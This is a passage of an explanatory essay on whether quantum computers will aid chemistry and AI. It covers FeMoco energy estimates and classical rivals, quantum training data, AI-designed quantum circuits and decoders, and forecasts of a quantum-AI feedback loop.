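Phase estimation therefore uses extra control qubits, each in an even combination of 0 and 1. The simulated molecule evolves only in the part of the state where the control qubit is 1, so the turning shows up as a difference between that qubit's two amplitudes. Successive control qubits switch on the evolution for 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time, and so on. The quantum Fourier transform, which finds the period in Shor's algorithm, then converts these differences into a binary number. If the amplitudes turn by 5/16 of a circle per unit of time, measuring four control qubits gives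 0101, which is 5 in binary. Each extra binary digit doubles the length of the run, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as long.

The method also needs a good starting state. Each run gives the energy of one of the molecule's possible states, with a probability equal to that state's share of the starting state. If the lowest-energy state makes up 80% of the starting state, most runs give the right answer, but if it makes up one part in ten million, getting the right answer takes about ten million runs.

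### FeMoco and its falling estimates

FeMoco is the part of the enzyme nitrogenase where nitrogen from the air becomes ammonia. Its core contains seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and one carbon atom. The enzyme works at room temperature, while the industrial process that makes ammonia for fertiliser needs high temperatures and pressures. Chemists still don't know exactly how the enzyme makes ammonia.

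Reiher and colleagues chose FeMoco to show what a quantum computer could do for chemistry, and later researchers have used it to compare algorithms, mostly with two simplified models of it that have 54 and 76 orbitals. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) lists successive estimates of what it would take to find the lowest energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which chemists call chemical accuracy.

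| Year | Main change | Logical qubits, 54 orbitals | Toffoli gates | Logical qubits, 76 orbitals | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | first estimate | 111 | 5 × 10^13 | | |
| 2019 | better way to encode the energy | 3,320 | 9.5 × 10^10 | 3,628 | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| 2020 | compressed electron repulsion | 2,142 | 5.3 × 10^9 | 2,196 | 3.2 × 10^10 |
| 2024–25 | use of symmetries | 1,994 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 1,512 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
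| 2025 | spectrum amplification | 1,137 | 3.4 × 10^8 | 1,459 | 1.0 × 10^9 |

The gate count for the smaller model fell about 150,000-fold. Much of the reduction came from compressing the description of how electrons repel one another. For 76 orbitals, the full description takes 76^4, or about 33 million, numbers before allowing for symmetry. Algorithm designers approximate these numbers with products of much smaller tables.

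Low and colleagues added spectrum amplification, which estimates the square root of the energy's distance above a known lower limit. Suppose the energy is 0.01 above that limit and the error must be at most 0.001. The square root is 0.1, and an error of 0.005 in the root changes its square by only about 0.001. The computer's estimate can therefore have an error five times as large, which shortens the run as long as the square root isn't much harder to simulate.

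The first runtime estimates used optimistic assumptions about hardware. Reiher and colleagues estimated 12 days by assuming a logical gate every 10 nanoseconds. At the 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate that Babbush and colleagues estimated, the 2017 design would take about 270 years and the 2025 design for the larger model about two days. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (Fu and Shang, 2026) reports that Low and colleagues' figure for that model is 8.6 hours on 4.5 million physical qubits. Fu and Shang found a more efficient way to perform the most common operation, which cuts the runtime by about another tenth.

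Other hardware might need far fewer qubits. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimate that 6,808 cat qubits could handle the 54-orbital model in just under a day. They work for Alice & Bob, which makes cat qubits. Their figure assumes that one of the two basic types of error occurs at a rate of only about 10^−16. If that rate is 10^−11, they estimate about 12,000 qubits.

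A quantum computer able to run the FeMoco calculation would be close to able to break RSA-2048 encryption. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) compares the 76-orbital model of FeMoco with Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048. Gidney's design needs slightly fewer logical qubits but 6.5 times as many Toffoli gates.

### The classical answer

Reiher and colleagues chose FeMoco because it seemed too hard for classical computers. A classical calculation handled the 54-orbital model in 2019. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy of the 76-orbital model.

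Zhai and colleagues found that FeMoco's low-energy states are mostly simple, and that the difficulty is finding the right one among many candidates. The iron atoms' spins can point up or down in 35 relevant patterns. Each pattern allows 18 ways to place three extra electrons on the iron atoms, and each of those electrons can occupy any of five orbitals, which gives 35 × 18 × 5^3, or 78,750 candidates. They ranked these with a method that takes little compute, kept 840, and applied more accurate methods to fewer and fewer of them.

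Zhai and colleagues studied the best candidates with two independent methods, high-order coupled cluster and the density matrix renormalisation group. The second method stores the quantum state as a chain of tables and becomes more accurate as the tables grow. They extrapolated the results of each method to estimate the exact energy, and the two estimates differed by only 0.6 kilocalories per mole. Their more cautious estimate has an uncertainty of 1.25 kilocalories per mole.

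This is strong evidence but not a guarantee, because there is no theory of how accurate the extrapolations are. The lowest energy computed without extrapolation is a definite upper bound on the true value, and it is 8.8 kilocalories per mole above the estimate. A quantum computer could still provide a valuable check on the estimate.

The speed comparison for FeMoco depends on how much certainty the chemist wants. At its ideal speed, the Frontier supercomputer would finish the extrapolated calculation in 46 seconds, though the actual calculation used about 2.8 million processor-core hours on other machines. Reaching chemical accuracy without extrapolation would take Frontier 22.9 hours at that ideal speed, compared with 8.6 hours for the quantum algorithm. Kroell and colleagues therefore treat FeMoco as a benchmark, not as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

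### What a chemist would gain from the energy

Explaining how nitrogenase works requires calculating more than one energy. Reiher and colleagues describe the full procedure, in which chemists calculate the energy of each stable intermediate and of the barriers between them, then convert the differences into reaction rates. A complicated mechanism can have thousands of steps.

Reaction rates depend exponentially on the height of the energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy, changes a predicted rate by a factor of about five. That can leave a chemist unsure which of two routes the reaction takes. Reiher and colleagues aimed for about 0.06 kilocalories per mole, which would keep the error in the rate to around 11%. Ten times the precision would lengthen the 8.6-hour run to about 86 hours, and one machine would then need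 about ten years to calculate a thousand energies.

The 76-orbital model also leaves out other electrons and the motion of the surrounding protein. When Zhai and colleagues added them, the same three families of spin patterns stayed lowest in energy. They argue that classical methods that need less computation may be good enough to work out the mechanism, now that chemists know which states to look for.

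Even with a complete mechanism, someone would still have to design a durable catalyst, make it cheaply and build plants that use it before there was a new way to make fertiliser. In 2016 Reiher and colleagues knew of only three synthetic catalysts of a comparable type that worked under ambient conditions, and all three broke down after fewer than a dozen reactions.

### Does chemistry offer an exponential speedup?

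FeMoco might just be an unlucky example. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined the wider claim that quantum computers can find lowest energies exponentially faster for typical molecules. The team included Babbush of Google and John Preskill of Caltech, neither of whom is hostile to quantum computing.

The claim holds only if a quantum computer can prepare a good starting state efficiently and classical methods take exponentially long to find the energy. Lee and colleagues looked for molecules that meet both conditions and found no convincing evidence of any.

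Starting states get worse as molecules grow. If a molecule has 100 independent parts and the starting state is 90% right for each, it is right for the whole molecule only about 0.003% of the time. In iron-sulphur clusters, the best single arrangement of electrons made up a share of the true state that fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about one in ten million for FeMoco. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that begins with an easy problem and slowly changes it into the real one. On a small 24-qubit model, the time needed varied by a factor of 100 million depending on the starting problem, and choosing a good one required almost as much knowledge as solving the original.

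Classical methods scaled better than the claim requires. For chains of up to 120 carbon atoms, the computation needed for an accurate coupled cluster method grew almost in proportion to the chain's length. Classical methods also handled simplified models of magnets with 1,000 sites without exponential growth in computation. These examples don't prove that every useful molecule is easy for classical computers, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that they do.

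The later FeMoco calculation illustrates their argument. Zhai and colleagues let electrons of opposite spin occupy different orbitals and found a single arrangement with an overlap of 0.45 with their best approximate state. A quantum computer starting from that arrangement would need only a few runs. But the same insight allowed classical computers to estimate the energy.

A classical computer's approximation of a molecule's state can be too inaccurate for chemistry but still good enough to start a quantum computation. Suppose the approximation is 90% correct and the other 10% has an energy 20 kilocalories per mole too high. Its average energy is then 2 kilocalories per mole too high, twice the limit for chemical accuracy. Starting from the same state, quantum phase estimation would give the correct energy in nine runs out of ten. Low and colleagues expect this to be true of many interesting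 molecules.

A useful speedup also doesn't have to be exponential, as Lee and colleagues accept. Low and colleagues' results for models with up to 150 orbitals imply that the number of quantum gates grows roughly as the number of orbitals to the power 2.1. The computation required by the most widely used accurate form of coupled cluster, a classical method, grows as the seventh power. Doubling the size of the molecule therefore multiplies the number of quantum gates by about 4 and the amount of classical computation by 128. This speedup is more than cubic, and even a cubic speedup can be useful in practice where a quadratic one can't. However, classical shortcuts avoid much of this growth for molecules that aren't strongly correlated, so a quantum advantage is most likely for strongly correlated molecules that still allow a good starting state.

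*Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024) adds that chemists care about molecules of limited size and answers of limited precision. In that range, how fast computing time grows with problem size can't alone show whether a quantum computer would beat a classical one, so each proposed application needs its own comparison.

### Why simulating change is more promising

Simulating a system's dynamics, or how it changes over time, can start from a simple state, which avoids the main difficulty in computing lowest energies. It also becomes harder for classical computers as the simulated time increases. As particles interact, more of them become entangled, and classical methods need larger tables to store the state. If entanglement increases steadily, the tables grow exponentially with the simulated time, while the number of quantum gates grows only roughly in proportion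 to it.

Early experiments are consistent with this. Preskill said in a December 2025 talk, published by Quantum Frontiers as *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, that classical methods are reasonably good at the static properties of the two-dimensional Fermi-Hubbard model but struggle with its dynamics. Quantinuum and Google processors had simulated those dynamics on a 6 × 6 grid, using circuits with more than 4,000 two-qubit gates. The grid needs 72 qubits, too many for a classical computer to track every amplitude. The quantum results disagreed with approximate classical ones, and the team from the company Phasecraft argued that the quantum results were more trustworthy.

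Not all dynamics are hard to simulate, though. Lee and colleagues point out that heavy atoms often move almost classically and that contact with the surroundings can destroy quantum effects. Chemists also calculate lowest energies far more often than dynamics, so dynamics, where the case for quantum computers is stronger, makes up a smaller share of current work.

### Quantum computers as a source of training data

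If a quantum computer's results were used to train a classical AI model, they could help chemists study many more molecules than the quantum computer simulated. Chemists already train models on detailed calculations for a limited set of molecules, then use them to predict the properties of others in a fraction of the time. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, argue that such a model can only be as accurate as its training data, and that data from classical computers is poor where electrons are strongly correlated. Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory.

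Spiropulu and Neven give nuclear fusion as one example. As fuel in a laser-driven reactor starts to ignite, fast helium nuclei pass through a dense plasma of electrons, and engineers need to know how strongly the plasma slows them at each temperature. Experiments reach these conditions for nanoseconds at most. They estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A future fault-tolerant quantum computer could simulate the electrons instead, and a quantum advantage is most likely in problems like this one, which involve dynamics.

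Their other main example is the shape of proteins. Google DeepMind trained its protein model, AlphaFold, on a database that took fifty years to assemble, and data is scarce for proteins attached to membranes or to drug molecules. Magnetic resonance experiments could supply more. Atomic nuclei act like tiny magnets, and the interaction between two of them weakens with the cube of their distance, so the way a disturbance spreads among them contains information about the protein's shape. A quantum computer would simulate the spreading for different possible shapes, and researchers would look for the shape whose simulation matches the experiment. Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have tried this on small organic molecules, but a protein has far more nuclei.

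Tomašev and colleagues suspect that quantum computers may first have a real-world effect on AI by providing training data. Theorists have proved that for some quantum problems, a simple classical model can give good answers once it has suitable data. Factoring probably isn't one of those problems. Tomašev and colleagues are less confident about applications in general, and describe the small number of concrete ones as an existential risk for quantum computing.

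The small amount of data a quantum computer could produce is a serious limitation. At 8.6 hours per energy calculation, one machine could produce about 1,000 results a year for systems as large as FeMoco, while a training set that Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in 2025 has more than 100 million classical calculations. Smaller molecules would be quicker. Based on Fu and Shang's gate count, a cluster with two iron and two sulphur atoms would take about 20 minutes at the same speed, but classical computers can already solve that cluster exactly. Quantum data would therefore have to come from larger systems, and each result would have to improve the model a lot.

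### Competition from classical AI

AI on classical computers is also getting better at the same problems. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network called Skala to improve density functional theory, the fast approximation behind most calculations in chemistry. They trained it on data from slower classical methods, and it reached chemical accuracy for the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms. Spiropulu and Neven propose the same approach, but using a quantum computer.

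Strongly correlated materials are harder because models have little reliable data to learn from. For FeMoco, versions of density functional theory differ on which states have the lowest energy. Preskill expects data from quantum experiments and simulations to make classical AI better at predicting new molecules and materials, though he finds the practical impact hard to foresee. But Zhai and colleagues propose training models on their new classical results, so quantum computers may not be the only source of such data.

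Some AI models need no outside data. One is the neural quantum state, a neural network that represents the amplitudes of a quantum system and is trained by adjusting it to lower the system's energy. Tomašev and colleagues say that training these networks is still very difficult for large, strongly correlated systems. If researchers overcome this difficulty, quantum computers would lose part of their most promising use in chemistry.

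### The 12,635-atom protein

Some organisations say quantum computers already help them. In CBINEWS's *量子计算借力AI加速落地，已经有公司开始用了* (2026), Lara Jehi, chief research information officer at the American hospital group Cleveland Clinic, says quantum computers could simulate at most ten atoms in autumn 2024. She says her institution has since simulated protein complexes of up to 12,635 atoms, which would have been impossible with classical computing alone.

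The quantum processor can't have simulated the whole protein. Even at one qubit per atom, far too few to describe the electrons, that would take 12,635 qubits, more than any existing quantum computer has. The work can be divided in the way Jehi describes for the clinic's studies of drugs binding to proteins. Classical computing finds the fragments that need extra precision, and the quantum computer simulates only those. The 12,635 atoms are therefore the size of the combined calculation, most of which is classical, so comparing that number with ten atoms is a poor measure of progress in quantum hardware.

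The claim that classical computers couldn't do the same is also doubtful without a direct comparison. Lee and colleagues report that an accurate coupled cluster method routinely handles systems with thousands of electrons on a few processor cores. The quantum approach could become useful as quantum processors improve, because a small fragment may well be the only strongly correlated part of a protein. Jehi said clinical use would require simulations of about a million atoms, which she expects within one or two years.

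### What limits a faster research programme

A drug company does much more than simulate molecules. In a 2010 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly gave typical durations for each stage of drug development.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Find a compound that acts on the biological target | 1.0 |
| Develop it into a promising lead | 1.5 |
| Improve the lead | 2.0 |
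| Test safety in the laboratory and in animals | 1.0 |
| Phase I trial | 1.5 |
| Phase II trial | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 |

The whole programme takes 13.5 years. Simulation matters most in the first three stages, which take 4.5 years. If a quantum computer made all three instantaneous, the programme would take 9 years, and Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.5. But chemists spend much of those 4.5 years making compounds and testing them. If simulation accounts for a fifth of the 4.5 years, making it instantaneous saves less than 11 months, for an overall speedup of 1.07.

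Better simulation could help more by improving the choice of drug than by saving time. Paul and colleagues put the chance of success in Phase II at 34%. Raising it to 50% would give a company nearly 1.5 times as many drugs from the same number of trials. However, drugs often fail in Phase II because acting on the chosen target doesn't help patients enough, and calculating more accurately how tightly a molecule binds to the target wouldn't reveal that.

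New materials face similar delays. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative said in 2011 that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. Engineers have to optimise the material, design products around it, certify it and learn to manufacture it. If better simulation removed two years from a 15-year programme, development would be about 1.15 times as fast.

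## Could AI bring quantum computers sooner?

AI has already reduced the number of qubits and operations that some quantum algorithms need, and it helps engineers correct errors and keep lasers tuned. This could bring useful quantum computers forward by a few years, but much of the remaining work is building hardware, where AI helps less. AI also improves classical methods, which makes them harder for quantum computers to outperform. There is good evidence that AI helps quantum computing, but not yet that quantum computing helps AI, which the feedback loop some people expect would also require.

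### Decoders and lasers

A neural network can learn to decode error checks by training on simulated errors. In April 2026, Mikhail Lukin, Susanne Yelin and colleagues described a decoder of this kind that had error rates up to 17 times lower than existing versions and ran thousands of times faster, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team receives $12 million in federal funds to advance quantum computing* (2026).

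A 17-fold improvement saves relatively few qubits. If errors fall tenfold each time the code distance rises by 2, the better decoder is equivalent to slightly more than one such step. Going from distance 25 to 23 in the surface code saves about 15% of the physical qubits. The saving is larger if the decoder also makes errors fall faster as the code grows.

The extra speed may matter more, because decoding has to keep up with the quantum computer. Iceberg Quantum now estimates that its Pinnacle design could break RSA-2048 in 3.7 days with about 72,000 physical qubits, down from about a month with under 100,000. Lupa.cz attributes the new estimate to efficient codes and a decoder that needs about four microseconds per round. It does not mention AI, so decoders can evidently improve a great deal by other means too.

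AI has also helped with calibration and control. Neutral-atom machines use lasers that must stay at precise frequencies. If one drifts too far, the machine stops until a specialist resets it. At QuEra, four specialists spent about three weeks writing a recovery program that handled only the faults they had foreseen (BitMAT's *QuEra automatizza con Anthropic un sistema laser per computer quantistici*). QuEra then gave the problem to Anthropic's model Claude, which ran experiments on a test bench, including overnight, and wrote its own program. That program restored the laser system within seconds in 695 of 700 timed trials across seven types of fault, and never falsely reported success (The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*).

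Manual recovery could take up to half an hour. But QuEra's 256-qubit Aquila is already available more than 99% of the time, so faster recovery adds little computing time today. It will matter more for later machines, which will use more lasers and may be far from the engineers who understand them. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* reports that QuEra plans to try the method on other parts of its computers, and that Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in Claude's physical and spatial reasoning.

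### Circuits designed by a language model

The largest reported savings come from *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra. They asked Claude Mythos 5 to design circuits for eight tasks in numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory, each a building block of larger algorithms. For seven of the tasks, the new circuit needs fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published design. For the eighth, modular inversion, Claude found a new trade-off between qubits and Toffoli gates.

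Claude wrote each design as a Python program. A separate program checked that the design was correct and scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of gates, and Claude used the results to revise the design. In early experiments, Claude tended to doubt real improvements and return to familiar methods, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. The researchers therefore had it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally told it to search more widely.

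This only works if checking is quick. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) explain why it can be in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*. Classical computers can't check arbitrary quantum circuits with more than roughly 40 qubits. But many of the circuits that use the most resources only rearrange bits and change the phases, or directions, of amplitudes. If the input is a definite string of bits, the output is too, so a simulator only has to store one bit per qubit. A circuit that fails on at least 1% of inputs has less than a one in 10^38 chance of passing 10,240 random tests.

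Modular inversion, a kind of division that uses only remainders, was one of the harder tasks. It accounts for most of the work in adding two points on an elliptic curve, the central step in breaking elliptic-curve encryption. A classical method called divsteps computes the inverse in a long series of steps, each chosen based on the current numbers. A classical computer can discard the record of these choices, but a quantum circuit has to be reversible, so designers expected to need many qubits to store that record.

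Claude's first rules worked for small numbers but failed at 256 bits, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán*. After 53 hours, Claude had found a formula that recovers each choice from the numbers that remain. The key mathematical claims passed a check in Lean that did not cover the whole circuit.

### Do weak baselines explain the largest gains?

The improvements in the study, measured as the reduction in qubits multiplied by gates, range from 4.1-fold for a chemistry routine to more than 9,100-fold for a decoder of Hermitian codes. That decoder is part of Decoded Quantum Interferometry, the optimisation algorithm from 2024, and runs inside the quantum computation instead of correcting the machine's own errors. Its qubit count fell 79-fold, from about 190,000 to 2,395, which implies that its gate count fell about 115-fold.

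An unpolished baseline probably explains much of that result, since the algorithm was only two years old and few people had had time to design efficient decoders for it. For a related decoder, of Reed-Solomon codes, Claude used one-twelfth as many gates as a baseline from Google's quantum computing group. Khattar and colleagues, who work in that group, report that their own AI agents also significantly improved on the published designs for this decoder and two other tasks.

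Researchers have studied elliptic curves for much longer, and the size of the gain there depends on which earlier design we use for comparison. The table below shows the figures Tuổi Trẻ reports for point addition, and we calculated the last column from the other two.

| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.5 million | 58 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.7 billion |
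| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

The widely reported 17-fold cut in gates is relative to the first row, a design that uses as few qubits as possible. By the study's own measure, Schrottenloher's earlier circuit requires about a quarter fewer resources than this design of Claude's. Claude's design is still valuable for a machine with few qubits, since it needs a third fewer than Schrottenloher's, and it is one of a family of designs with different trade-offs.

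In the Reed-Solomon decoder, Claude cut a reserve of temporary qubits from 665 to 19, but Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* warns that this reserve was only part of the circuit's memory. The smaller reserve runs out about once in 10,000 runs. According to a bound derived by Khattar and colleagues, a failure rate that low changes the probability of any later measurement result by at most two percentage points, provided the test inputs resemble the real ones.

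Human experts have made gains of similar size. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, writes that a year earlier he had found a way to cut the resources needed to attack elliptic-curve encryption by a factor of ten, also by improving point addition. But AI makes this kind of work faster and opens it to more people. After Google's group released its testing software in March 2026, more than 100 people joined a public contest to improve circuits for point addition. Most had no background in quantum computing, but with AI coding agents they roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates.

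### From a better circuit to a better algorithm

A large improvement in one building block can shrink to a small one in the full algorithm. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported results from teams of agents running its Gemini 4 model. CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs* gives a 290-fold speedup for arcsin, a mathematical routine that several algorithms use. The full algorithms improved less, by 11.8-fold for a fusion simulation, eightfold for a light-sensitive molecule and 2.5-fold for an enzyme that breaks down medicines. The improved fusion simulation still needs 4,338 logical qubits, more than twice as many as IBM plans for its Blue Jay computer in 2033 or later.

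DeepMind used Lean to prove that the designs were correct. This use of theorem proving is more useful to people building quantum computers than the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because they can confirm that a circuit works before any machine is large enough to run it.

The number of qubits times the number of gates is also only a rough measure of how much hardware a circuit needs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) uses a similar score and notes that it suits surface-code machines. With codes that store idle qubits more compactly, removing idle qubits saves less hardware.

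AI is starting to design the error-correction circuits too. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a language model that designs circuits for preparing logical qubits, running gates on them and moving data between codes. Researchers have mostly designed these circuits by hand, because a single fault can spread into more errors than the code can correct. The method needs far fewer simulations than reinforcement learning, an older approach based on trial and error. Lukin's group now leads a $12 million American project to use AI to design codes and decoders for particular scientific problems, and to test them on real machines.

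For codebreaking, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) claims a design with less than a sixth of the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's 2025 circuit. But a design with fewer gates can need more qubits, as Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design did.

### What AI can't shorten

Better designs could bring a codebreaking quantum computer sooner by reducing the number of physical qubits it needs. Using the middle values in the formula behind the "Quantum Horizon" forecast, each further halving of that number saves about 1.5 years, and a further tenfold reduction saves about 5 years. Reducing only the number of gates shortens the computation, but it brings the date forward only if designers can trade the time saved for fewer qubits.

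In the middle case, the forecast allows a readiness lag of 7 years for turning enough qubits into a working fault-tolerant computer. Better designs would not remove this lag, even if AI shrank the 10,000-atom design to fit on a machine of today's size. AI could shorten the lag through better decoding and control, but no one has measured by how much.

Current hardware is far from running even the improved circuits. IBM (2026) announced in July that it had run 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits. A T gate is a simpler non-Clifford gate than a Toffoli, which counts as about four T gates. Claude's circuit for a single point addition needs about 16 million T gates, some 34,000 times as many as IBM ran, and breaking a key takes many additions. The US Department of Energy wants a machine by late 2028 that has 100 logical qubits and can run 100,000 hard operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM,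 ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform*. That is more than 200 times as many operations as IBM has shown.

Closing the gap requires better hardware, which improves more slowly than software. A program can score a new circuit in seconds, but a new superconducting chip has to be manufactured, cooled and measured before anyone knows whether it is better. AI might reduce the number of attempts by suggesting better designs or finding the causes of faults. But it can't make a chip factory run much faster, and engineers still have to wait for suppliers to deliver refrigerators and lasers. In December 2025, DARPA's Joe Altepeter said his programme had found "huge obstacles" for every type of hardware it examined, though none that ruled out success (Jacobs, *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025*).

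### AI also helps the competition

The same AI tools can speed up classical programs, and neural networks already make some chemistry calculations on ordinary computers more accurate. How much these classical improvements matter depends on the kind of quantum speedup. In Babbush and colleagues' annealing example, which has a quadratic speedup, making the quantum steps ten times faster cuts the break-even time against 1,000 classical processors from 880 years to 8.8. If AI also made the classical steps ten times faster, the break-even time would rise to 88 years.

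Equal improvements on both sides therefore favour the quantum computer, but in this example not by enough to make it useful. When the quantum speedup is exponential, making the classical steps ten times faster hardly moves the crossover point. A new classical algorithm is a greater threat because it could remove that speedup, as Tang's did for recommendations. An AI system that can search through many algorithms might find more such algorithms.

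Classical methods have caught up quickly before. The philosopher Amit Hagar claims that, with one exception, every leading demonstration of quantum advantage on early, noisy machines lost its advantage within 18 months. Either a classical computer reproduced the result, or researchers showed the problem was easier than it had seemed. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson rejects the view that these experiments failed. Hagar's claim concerns machines without full error correction, so it is weak evidence about Shor's algorithm on a large fault-tolerant machine, and it isn't about AI. It is more relevant to chemistry, where the size of the quantum advantage is already uncertain.

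### Is there a feedback loop?

A feedback loop would need AI to improve quantum computers and quantum computers to improve AI. AI has produced measured improvements in decoding, laser control and circuit design, although nobody has yet shown that it will make a large quantum computer arrive sooner. No known quantum algorithm would speed up the training of a large language model from start to finish, so supporters of the idea usually point to quantum computers as a source of training data.

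Quantinuum's *Teaching AI with Quantum Data* (2026) describes a project with Nvidia and the drug company Pfizer that aims to use AI to help quantum computing and quantum data to help AI. A transformer generates circuits that prepare molecules in their lowest-energy state. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers: AI Can Learn to Build Quantum Circuits For Drug Molecules* reports that the transformer does this thousands of times faster than ADAPT-VQE, a standard method that builds each circuit through repeated optimisation. The team tried the approach on Helios with imipramine, an antidepressant. The speedup is in designing the circuit, not in running it, so this is another case of AI helping quantum computing. Large AI models that learn from quantum data are still a long-term aim.

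Even if quantum data does improve AI, the feedback loop could be weak. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI makes quantum computers 5% better, and a 5% improvement in quantum computers makes AI 0.05% better. Each trip around the loop returns one two-hundredth of the gain that started it, and all the trips together add about 0.5% to the original gain. These numbers are invented, but they show that the loop can be weak even when its first link is strong, if the second is very weak. A model trained on quantum data might also predict new materials well without being any better at designing circuits or decoders, and then the improvement would not feed back into quantum computing.

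## How much would a breakthrough change forecasts of acceleration?

Most expected quantum breakthroughs would change forecasts of AI progress by days or months. A new algorithm that sped up AI training could change those forecasts by years, but nobody knows of one. Better simulation of matter could speed up technology by helping to develop new materials, but these take a decade or more to reach the market. The dates in some recent AI forecasts are also earlier than any company's planned date for a large quantum computer.

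### The argument for "Quantum AI"

Spiropulu and Neven make one of the most ambitious claims. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI", meaning AI with access to quantum hardware, by its hundredth anniversary. That is 2050 if we count from Alan Turing's paper on thinking machines, or 2056 from the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field.

They argue that better hardware has driven most of AI's progress and that this hardware is running into limits of cost and energy. They also argue that the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform, and that quantum physics allows more of them than classical computers use. They conclude that the most advanced AI will eventually use quantum operations.

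A fault-tolerant quantum computer can do everything a classical one can, but each step takes far longer. The argument from physics is about which computations are possible, so it doesn't show that any quantum algorithm would save enough steps in training AI to make up for the slower speed of each step.

Spiropulu and Neven point to a quantum algorithm for training certain wide and deep neural networks. For a network with n weights that learns from n examples in t passes, the classical work grows as t × n², because every example has to go through every weight in each pass. The quantum work grows as n + t × log n, where n is for loading the data into a quantum memory (QRAM) and log n is for each pass. If n is a trillion and there is one pass, classical training takes about 10^24 steps and quantum training about 10^12.

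Most of this saving disappears when we count time instead of steps. If training takes six operations per weight for each example, 100,000 AI chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in under two days. A superconducting quantum computer would take 5.4 years just to load a trillion numbers at one Toffoli gate each. Developers could reuse the loaded data for other networks, as Spiropulu and Neven suggest, but they would have to train more than 1,100 networks to make up for the loading time. Loading in parallel would help, though Spiropulu and Neven accept that building a fast, fault-tolerant QRAM is still an open problem.

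*The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that quantum computers might be able to meet AI's exponentially growing demand for computing because they offer exponential speedups. But AI's demand grows exponentially over time, while a quantum speedup is exponential in the size of one particular kind of problem. Most of AI's demand is for matrix arithmetic, and a machine that factors numbers exponentially faster doesn't help with that.

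### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is known for a chart of how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money has bought since about 1900. The line keeps rising as each technology replaces the last, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next. *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing's Inevitable Role*, an article on the trade blog Quantum Zeitgeist, suggests that quantum computers may be the only way to continue this trend once classical chips reach their limits.

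A quantum computer would be a large step backwards on Kurzweil's measure, operations per dollar. Choi and colleagues' figures imply that a classical computer performs about 100 million times as many operations per dollar as a quantum computer does after error correction. That gap equals 46 years of progress at 49% a year, Epoch AI's rate for AI chips.

Earlier changes of technology also sped up almost every program, because a transistor does the same logical work as a vacuum tube. A quantum computer, by contrast, needs a suitable algorithm for each problem. Quantum Zeitgeist acknowledges that classical computers will remain essential for the vast majority of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a single curve for all computing. It makes more sense to draw a separate curve for each task. A working codebreaking machine would make the curve for breaking encryption keys jump without changing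 the curve for multiplying matrices.

### Neven's law and the number of states

In December 2018, Google's researchers could use a laptop to reproduce a calculation from their best quantum chip. In January they needed a powerful desktop computer to match an improved chip, and in February they needed Google's server network, where they ran jobs on a million processors. Neven concluded that quantum computers were gaining on classical ones at a doubly exponential rate, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* (2019). Exponential growth runs 2, 4, 8, 16, while doubly exponential growth raises two to each of those powers, which gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536.

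Neven combined two exponential trends. The work of simulating a quantum chip roughly doubles with each extra qubit, and he believed the chips were improving exponentially. He also expected that in 2019 Google would perform a calculation beyond any classical computer, and Google announced one that October.

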